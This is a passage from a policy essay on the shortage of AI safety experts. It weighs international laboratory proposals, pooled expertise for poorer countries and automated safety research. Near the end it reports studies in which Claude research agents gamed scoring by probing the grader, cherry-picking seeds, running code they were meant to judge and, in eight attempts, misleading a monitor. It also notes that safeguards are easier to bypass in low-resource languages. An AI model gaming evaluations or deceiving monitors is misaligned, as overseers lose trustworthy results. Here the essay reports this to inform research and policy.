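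The American government could decide most questions alone. Decisions about the models' goals or about releasing their weights would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, if this proved technically possible, so that no country could use the models alone.

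Existing companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI would build the models under contract. This solves much of the hiring problem, since their experts could stay where they are. The project would also be a smaller change than it sounds, because the same people in the same companies might do most of the work. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and says many of the details are probably wrong.

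### A plan that would forbid rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes one secure facility where the world's leading experts would do all advanced AI development. Everywhere else, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and monitor the hardware needed for them. Safety researchers outside the facility would work on fundamental technical problems.

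*Taking control* (2023), which supports the same plan, adds that the facility would have an isolated network, security clearances and strict limits on access. MAGIC would attract researchers through its reputation, its funding and equipment that nobody else had. Researchers couldn't work on frontier AI anywhere else, so MAGIC would face much less competition for staff than the other laboratories. But many good researchers would struggle to get a clearance, and others wouldn't want to work in such a closed place.

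The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Members | Sites | Researchers | Existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers | A few core facilities | Recruit top people with ties to member countries | May share or license data |
| Juijn and colleagues | EU, others later | One talent hub, one to five compute sites | 3,000 staff | Help to pay and develop products |
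| Brundage | US-led, eventually worldwide | Possibly several | Combine companies' teams | Join and gradually pool compute |
| Forethought | US and eight other founders | Half of data centres in the US | Mostly contractors' staff | Build models under contract |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Multinational, with a worldwide ban | One secure facility | Leading experts from around the world | Must stop frontier development |

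### Could bridge powers bring researchers home?

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China. They suggest that bridge powers could "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers by offering high salaries and an inspiring project.

The number comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work where researchers choose labels for their own profiles. On 25 October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" and checked where they came from and where they worked. A person could qualify by either origin or workplace, so a French scientist who had spent 20 years at a company in California would count, and so would an American professor in London. The memo doesn't report how many of the 87 were already outside the United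 States and China and how many would have to move.

The phrase "countries other than the United States and China" also covers much more of the world than the partnership would. For example, it includes Russia and Iran, which are unlikely to join a group meant to protect democratic values.

Citations are a poor measure of the skills the laboratory would need. They build up over a career, so someone can be near the top of the list because of a statistical method from the 1990s. An engineer who recently ran training at a frontier company may have few citations, because the companies keep much of this work secret. The list also doesn't separate safety researchers from anyone else.

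It also doesn't show who would accept a job. If 30% of the 87 had worked on a frontier model in the past two years, and 20% of those were willing to move, the laboratory would get about five people. These percentages are guesses, but even generous ones give a number much smaller than 87.

The right five people could still make a big difference. Juijn and colleagues credit Geoffrey Irving in Britain and Paul Christiano in the United States with attracting other good researchers to their countries' government institutes. A few respected leaders could also attract researchers to a new laboratory, but it would then need hundreds of engineers. The 87 famous names are weak evidence of whether it could find them.

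Juijn and colleagues cite a study that found that 55% of top AI talent works in the United States and Britain. Of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe, 71% stayed to work there and a little over 13% left for the United States, but Juijn and colleagues think Europe is worse at keeping the very best.

Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta as evidence that talent matters. Meta had plenty of compute and data but, in their view, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. This is a good reason to take hiring seriously, but a new public laboratory might also struggle to recruit enough of these researchers if one of the world's richest companies did.

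### Cost

Juijn and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years and explain how they would spend €31.5 billion of it:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

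The project would cost €10.5 billion a year, more than three-quarters of the annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Staff account for only a seventh of this, even at an average of €500,000 per person per year. Juijn and colleagues think it unrealistic to take the money from the existing EU budget. They suggest that governments and companies share the cost or that EU countries borrow together, as they did on a much larger scale during the pandemic.

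The laboratory was supposed to be competitive by 2026, and its price has probably risen since the report proposing it was written. Abecassis and colleagues expected the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolated these figures from past growth, and some of the forecasts they cite are several times higher. A laboratory would also have to pay for experiments and failed runs.

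Supporters reply that much of the money would buy something useful even if the laboratory never caught up. It could rent its chips to companies and universities that don't have enough. Abecassis and colleagues add that the partnership would bring back researchers, build good datasets and help governments understand AI. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one, which spent less to build models not far behind the best ones.

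These replies are reasonable if the aim is economic independence, but the spending is hard to justify for safety alone. Juijn and colleagues' budget is more than 70 times the £360 million that Britain has given its institute. There aren't enough people to staff 70 such institutes, but a few more, sharing a large public cluster, would cost far less than a frontier laboratory.

### Permanent lag

A laboratory that caught up could fall behind again if its training budget didn't grow. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost 2.4 times as much each year. At that rate, if the laboratory's budget just covered one leading run in its first year and then stayed the same, a leading run would cost almost 14 times that budget after three years.

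The laboratory wouldn't stand still, because the cost of reaching older levels of performance falls, by about tenfold every two years on the estimates that Ho and colleagues cited. If the laboratory can match the frontier of year *s* when it has reached year *t*, then:

2.4^s = 10^((t − s)/2)

The left side is the original cost of the older run relative to the laboratory's budget, and the right side is how much cheaper that performance has become since. Solving the equation gives *s* ≈ 0.57*t*. After three years the laboratory could match models that led the field about 16 months earlier, and each year after that it would fall roughly five months further behind. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the laboratory quickly learns the efficient methods that companies keep secret.

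The laboratory's safety researchers would therefore still need to ask the companies for access to the most capable models, which the laboratory was meant to make unnecessary by building its own.

Juijn and colleagues accept that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies by using the same methods. They think companies copy one another because they can't take big risks, so a public laboratory could look for safer kinds of AI that the companies have neglected. The Centre for Future Generations argues that such a laboratory could quickly overtake the industry in some areas because companies invest far more in capability than in safety.

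This is a good reply, but it changes the project. Searching for safer designs might require many small experiments and few very large ones, at least at first. That focus would also make the laboratory less attractive to researchers who want to work on the most powerful models. The American-led plans mostly avoid the problem by including the companies that are already ahead.

### Slow politics

Brundage acknowledges that a joint project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He recommends letting private companies keep doing what they already do well, such as making chips, and deciding in advance how to close the project if it fails.

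European governments tend to divide money between countries. Juijn and colleagues cite a language-model project in which 16 EU countries shared a budget of less than €100 million, or about €6 million each. They want to bring researchers together in one place because talent is so scarce. Every country would like to host them, so a long argument over the choice of city could delay hiring.

Abecassis and colleagues admit that earlier international laboratories would need significant changes to keep pace with AI. They want managers who can act without waiting for consensus, but governments may be reluctant to give up control over billions of euros and a technology with military uses. Forethought recommends starting with a small group of founders, who could agree more quickly.

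### Another competitor in the race

A new frontier laboratory could push existing ones to move faster. Juijn and colleagues argue that competition has already led companies to cut corners on safety, but this is also a reason against adding a competitor.

Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. If the best researchers prefer to work for a responsible laboratory, other employers may have to become more responsible to keep them. This could happen, but they don't give an example of a frontier company that changed its behaviour for this reason. Many researchers who care about safety already work at those companies.

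European AI politics don't suggest a slow, careful project either. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September 2026. Less than three months later, President Macron told a conference in Paris that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and were "clearly convinced that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

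Forethought suggests that other democracies could use a rival laboratory as a threat. They might warn the United States that, unless it shared control of its project with them, they would race faster and take more risks, or sell model weights to China. The threat might work, but carrying it out would be very dangerous.

A laboratory 16 months behind probably wouldn't make OpenAI or Anthropic hurry much, so the race objection matters most if the laboratory succeeds. Supporters can answer that objection by assuming the laboratory will stay behind, or answer the objection about permanent lag by assuming it will get close enough to speed up the race, but they can't do both at once.

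Brundage and Forethought want to reduce the number of competitors by merging them. Forethought would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would speed up AI progress. In return, the project could pause for a few months at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on China. If China stayed outside the project and was close behind, the project would speed up the race without gaining much time to be careful.

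### Is enforcement the real shortage?

Some dangers persist because nobody can make a company deal with them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 even though Britain's institute had reportedly found ways round the model's safeguards. More researchers might have found more weaknesses, but neither they nor a multinational laboratory with its own models could have delayed the release.

People who see enforcement as the main problem would rather build a regulator than a laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that governments require risk assessments, advance approval and reports on data centre use. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the national regulatory systems. It would need expert evaluators but wouldn't have to train a frontier model.

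MAGIC combines a laboratory with an enforced ban on training frontier models elsewhere, and most of its safety benefit seems to come from the ban. If governments could enforce it, researchers would have much more time, wherever they worked. Otherwise, MAGIC would be one more competitor with unusually strict security. *Taking control* likewise says the compute limit would let MAGIC do research without getting drawn into a dangerous race.

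Supporters of a laboratory can reply that a regulator can't require a solution nobody has found, and Juijn and colleagues consider trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem. This is a strong argument for safety research, but a government could fund that research and strengthen its regulator without building a frontier model. The need for enforcement is therefore a more serious objection to an expensive frontier laboratory than to a smaller institute that advises regulators.

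### What governments had funded by December 2026

Von der Leyen officially supported the idea of a joint European laboratory in her guidelines for 2024 to 2029. She promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work between April and June 2027. That would be very fast for an international laboratory, and using public computers should help.

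EFAI is the closest thing yet to the laboratory that Juijn and colleagues wanted, but it is much smaller. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), private partners have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. If EFAI spent the full €160 million on staff each year, it could employ 320 people at Juijn and colleagues' average of €500,000.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI agents, puts the laboratory's compute at 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Juijn and colleagues' 200,000 superchips would contain 400,000 GPUs, so EFAI would have around 3% as many. It could do a great deal of research, but it couldn't match the largest training runs.

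The EFAI laboratory may not do safety research. Le Fil IA reports that it will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and Telecompaper describes its purpose as reducing Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Neither aim requires safety research, though new designs might turn out to be safer or easier to understand.

The seven founding countries do not include Britain, Canada, Japan or South Korea. EFAI therefore begins without the two countries that Leicht singled out for technical talent, and without Britain's experienced government testers.

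The EU is spending more on computing and industry. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Xinhua reported in November that von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion. This is close to what Juijn and colleagues asked for, but it will pay for seven centres rather than one laboratory with its own researchers. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five gigafactories to be delivering compute by 2027, which looks unlikely given how late bidding opened.

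Nineteen EU countries also plan to invest more than €10 billion in AI for industry, according to *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). A group including the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share at about 5% in 2025, so the share would have to triple while global capacity kept growing.

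The United States has not moved towards the joint project that Brundage and Forethought want, and its June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models was a step in the opposite direction.

EFAI's first hundred appointments should at least provide better evidence about talent than a list of citations. They will show how many recruits recently worked at a frontier company, how many moved to Europe for the job, and how many left a safety team to take it.

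## Using pooled expertise for countries that lack their own

European governments can pay for a laboratory such as EFAI, but most countries have neither the money nor the specialists. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, and the panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in 2026. According to Onmanorama (2026), the panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

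Ho and colleagues designed their Frontier AI Collaborative partly for societies that lack their own expertise. It would buy or develop AI systems suited to their languages, conditions and budgets, and supply some of the scarce experts who can make those systems safe to use.

### From pooled experts to a working system

Suppose a health ministry in West Africa wants an assistant that answers rural nurses' questions in Hausa. The team first has to find out what the nurses need, and Ho and colleagues expected the Collaborative to do this with local businesses, charities and governments. The team might learn that most questions are about which drugs are in stock, which a simple database could answer. A safety researcher adds little at this stage beyond warning the ministry against risky uses, such as letting the assistant calculate doses for newborns.

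Next, engineers adapt a model. The UN panel concluded in November 2026 that countries can do this at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel added that the data is the most reusable part but attracts the least investment.

Safety expertise matters most in testing. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's findings, reports that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages that have little training data. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison in English might therefore explain it in Hausa. Adapting a model can also accidentally weaken its refusals, so the team has to repeat the safety tests. Native speakers should write many of these tests, because a translated English test is likely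 to miss local slang, medicines and frauds.

The ministry then needs its own staff to run the tests, follow up nurses' complaints and switch the assistant off if it gives dangerous advice. This work continues for as long as the assistant is in use, because treatment guidelines and the models both change. If the visiting experts leave after a year and nobody local can repeat their tests, the ministry won't know whether the assistant is still safe.

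Pooling could save experts a lot of time. Suppose ten ministries would each need two researcher-years to test a similar assistant on their own, for a total of 20. If one team spends two researcher-years on the first country and can reuse most of that work, each of the other nine might take only half a researcher-year, for a total of 6.5. But if the languages and health systems differ so much that each later country takes 1.5 researcher-years, the total is 15.5 and pooling saves much less.

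### Gavi as a model

Gavi, which Ho and colleagues took as a model, is a partnership of governments, vaccine makers, foundations and UN agencies. It pools demand from dozens of low-income countries and buys their vaccines through UNICEF, the UN children's agency. A manufacturer may expand a factory to supply fifty poor countries when it wouldn't for one, and a single large buyer can negotiate a lower price.

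Gavi has also used an "advance market commitment", in which donors promise to help pay for a product if companies can supply it. Under a $1.5 billion scheme that began in 2009, manufacturers of a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia, received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply. In return, they agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50 a dose. The higher initial price helped pay for factories, and the ceiling kept the vaccine affordable afterwards.

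A similar contract could work for AI. Suppose a company would have to spend $20 million to make a model accurate and safe in ten neglected languages, and each of ten governments would pay $3 million for it. No single sale would cover the cost, but a joint contract worth $30 million would. The Collaborative could make payment conditional on the model passing tests in every language. The Collaborative's safety experts would write and mark the tests. This seems a good use of scarce experts, since a few could set the standard for ten countries.

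However, unlike a vaccine, a model that runs on a company's own servers can change or be withdrawn after delivery, so the contract would have to cover every update. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that governments should be able to cut off a model in an emergency and that this should be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

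Pooled buying also can't guarantee supply when powerful governments want the product for themselves. COVAX, a programme that Gavi helped to run during the COVID-19 pandemic, aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, home to one of COVAX's main suppliers, restricted exports. The American order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's models suggests that AI buyers face a similar risk. A Collaborative would be safer using open-weight models wherever they were good enough.

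### Obstacles other than access

Ho and colleagues doubted that access to AI would help much by itself. A cheaper licence doesn't help a nurse who has no electricity, and good advice about fertiliser doesn't help a farmer who can't afford any. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that about two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South.

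A Collaborative would therefore have to pay for education and infrastructure and help local companies use the technology. Ho and colleagues thought this would take substantial resources, and they weren't sure it would do more good than other development programmes. Their doubt is reasonable, because a development agency should spend $30 million on vaccines or nurses' salaries if that would improve people's health more than a language model would.

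The UN Innovation Network does report documented benefits from AI systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture, but this evidence supports narrow tools with an obvious use more than general access to frontier models. Narrow tools also need less of the scarcest expertise. An app that recognises cassava disease still needs careful testing, but the testers don't need to know how to train a frontier model not to blackmail people.

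### The spread of dangerous capabilities

A general-purpose model that helps a hospital's programmers can also help a criminal write malicious software. Ho and colleagues saw a conflict between giving many countries the benefits of advanced AI and keeping its dangerous abilities from spreading. The conflict is greatest for the Collaborative's more ambitious purposes, such as finding and repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure, because attackers could also use the ability to find those flaws.

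The danger depends on what the Collaborative hands out. A small model for diagnosing crop diseases adds almost none. Helping a ministry use an open-weight model safely adds little, since criminals can already get the same model. Giving dozens of governments the weights of a frontier model would be far riskier, because a thief would need only one careless government. Hosted access would reduce that risk, but the countries would depend on whoever ran the servers.

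Safety rules can look like a way to keep technology from poorer countries. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A Collaborative could answer this complaint by supplying useful, lower-risk systems and letting recipient countries help decide which models were too dangerous to share.

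### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry aims to build a shared AI model without gathering the data or the people in one place. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser (AI Alliance, 2026). The partners include Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in the United States and BharatGen, an AI project supported by the Indian government.

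In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, each partner trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends the changed weights to the others, so its data never leaves. The project plans to combine these weights into a common base model that each partner can adapt into a version it owns. By 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models this way, according to the AI Alliance.

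When the sites combined their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site also had more GPU and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. Training continued when a partner lost its connection, which is encouraging for countries with unreliable networks. But a country with a very slow cluster might still contribute and gain little.

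The most important result for safety was that training a model further on culturally relevant data changed its answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A government that tested only with a survey would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. Experienced evaluators are useful because they know to test open-ended use as well.

The AI Alliance wants to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and begin trials with governments and industry in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale effort could follow from summer 2027 if there is enough compute, data and money, but the roadmap gives no figures for these. The next stage covers training methods, cultural alignment and data management. So far, Tapestry pools engineering and data more than expertise on dangerous capabilities.

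### United Nations work on AI capacity

The General Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to South Centre (2026). Part of their job is to inform and improve efforts to build countries' AI capacity. The panel assesses existing research, so it is closer to Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI than to the Collaborative.

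The UN also has a network of centres for sharing expertise and training, which officials promoted at India's AI summit, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The Barbados summit included an appeal for more investment in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

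Most of this still needs funding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, but it had not been set up by late November. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN relies so heavily on private investment and expertise that its plans could make countries more dependent on large technology companies. That is a real danger if a company pays for a country's data centre, trains the staff and then sells the government its own model. Independent testers could at least tell the government whether the model was any good.

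Governments also disagree about how large a role the UN should play. On 25 November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Two months earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A Collaborative that needed American models would have to address American objections, perhaps by staying outside the UN.

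### Training people locally

Morocco wants to train and certify 200,000 AI workers by 2030, Boechat reports. Few of them are likely to study safety, but if even one in a thousand became a technical safety researcher, Morocco would have 200, equal to more than a fifth of the probable worldwide total in 2025.

Programmes that teach safety research are small. The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, has offered AI safety fellowships to African researchers. An international institution that pools safety researchers could expand programmes like this by paying senior researchers to supervise fellows remotely or to visit for six months at a time. Fellows would then need jobs at home, perhaps in the teams that test AI systems for their governments.

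### Would recruitment deepen the shortage?

A shared body that hired from poorer countries might leave them with even fewer experts. Such losses have been large in medicine. Michael Clemens and Gunilla Pettersson estimated that about a fifth of African-born doctors were working in rich countries in 2000.

The chance of a job abroad can also persuade more people to train. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides studied the Philippines after American visa policy changed how many foreign nurses could move to the United States. For each nurse who emigrated, about nine more people obtained a nursing licence. Many of them would otherwise have studied something else, but the Philippines still ended up with more nurses.

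Nursing schools in the Philippines were able to expand, which would be much harder for AI safety programmes that lack supervisors. Suppose a country has three senior safety researchers who each supervise three juniors. If a shared body hires one of the seniors, the country can train six juniors at a time instead of nine, however many students are inspired to apply. Recruiting juniors would do less harm, and some might return with skills they couldn't have learned at home.

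The loss to a country also depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. If a shared body hires a Kenyan researcher who was about to join a company in London, Kenya loses nothing extra. Kenya might gain if the body let her live in Nairobi and teach one day a week. For senior researchers who would have stayed in their home country, part-time or remote appointments seem much better than permanent moves. The body could also pay the home institution to train a replacement, although that would take years.

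### Competition between safety and development

Development work would compete with frontier safety research mainly for senior evaluators' time. Suppose a Collaborative has ten senior evaluators and adapts models for 20 countries a year. If each project takes one of them half a year, they have no time left to study frontier models. If local staff do most of the testing and a senior evaluator spends only two weeks reviewing each project, the 20 projects take 40 weeks, less than one person's working year.

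Some work serves both goals. If a model's safeguards are weaker in Hausa, a criminal in Paris can translate a request into it, so finding and fixing the weakness protects people everywhere. Hausa speakers are better placed to find it than most researchers at a frontier company. There is little overlap, however, between other kinds of work, for example improving a crop-disease app for farmers and studying whether a frontier model would sabotage its developers' code.

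Ho and colleagues wrote that pooling might help a Collaborative reach "one or more" of its aims faster, so one aim could gain at another's expense. Governments that join for better health services may object if the best staff spend their time on distant risks, and those that join for safety may object if the staff work on health services instead. Separate budgets would make the choice visible, but the members would still have to agree how to divide the ten senior evaluators.

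## Whether AI systems that do research end the shortage

Those ten senior evaluators could get more done if AI agents took over part of their work. By late 2026, agents were writing most of the code at some frontier companies and had beaten human researchers on a few narrow safety problems. But people still chose most of the problems and decided which results to believe, and the people who did this well were already the scarcest.

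### Which steps AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents between January and August 2026. It divides research into six phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), following a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so agents may influence planning more than that fraction suggests.

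Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found that, in about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

OpenAI now has what it calls an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

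Agents are also getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with its researchers' at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents can do the mechanical part of checking, too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

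A safety project now divides up roughly like this:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Mostly people |
| Designing the test | Mostly people |
| Writing the code | Mostly AI at frontier companies |
| Running experiments | Increasingly AI, with people stepping in |
| Checking results | AI reruns and reviews code, people look for flaws it misses |
| Deciding what to trust | People |

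### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the strong model has to become more accurate than the model that produced them.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine Claude agents. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.5 would mean that the strong model was right 70% of the time.

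Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in compute and model use. The comparison favored the agents, because they had 800 hours between them and could invent new methods. Even so, few safety teams could hire anyone to do comparable work for $18,000.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In a coding version of the task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. This cheating probably makes the score of 0.97 somewhat too high, although Wen and colleagues had picked the dataset that was hardest to cheat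 on.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems it had not been developed for. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had set it up badly.

### Ten alignment failures

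In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a stronger model and more safeguards against cheating. They asked agents to fix ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one more benchmark from them entirely. The researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

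The best method for reducing reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) closed 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best results were 82% for deception and only 26% for flattery. The best method for each problem also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Most good researchers would do badly if they had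 to submit their first idea untested.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. But in the earlier study, agents did much better when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, because they otherwise tried the same few approaches. The newer model may need less help, or the literature survey that all of its agents read may have helped in the same way. Neither study included an experienced researcher working alongside the agents throughout, which is how people would probably use them.

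A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

In the most impressive test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten problems in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

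Both studies come largely from Anthropic and test its own models on problems that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. They also cite an argument that automated researchers are most dangerous on work that is hard to judge, where people may not notice the AI's mistakes. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

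### Anthropic's estimate of 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

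None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. The rise since February is probably too large to be only measurement error. The 26% figure is less certain, because a Claude model may judge Claude's contribution too generously. That figure also covers AI research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

Outside evidence supports a large speed-up. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses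 that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* makes the broader complaint that almost everything known about research automation comes from patchy, voluntary company releases.

### Why judgement could become scarcer

The hiring managers and research leads MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed a program badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite. MATS Research calls this the "automation paradox", because tools that make coding easier may raise the standard people have to meet to be useful.

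These are impressions from interviews, but Anthropic's study of coding sessions is consistent with them. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject they were working on.

The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical ones thought that Connectors, who start new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years. Yet the field is training thousands of newcomers, mainly to run experiments. Juniors also learn judgement by running experiments and having someone explain what they did wrong. If a senior researcher replaces three juniors with agents, the team may produce more this year, but nobody on it will be learning to become a senior researcher.

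Agents could also help train researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If agents answer routine questions, a senior researcher may be able to supervise five juniors instead of three and focus on which experiments are worth doing. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger.

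### The fivefold limit

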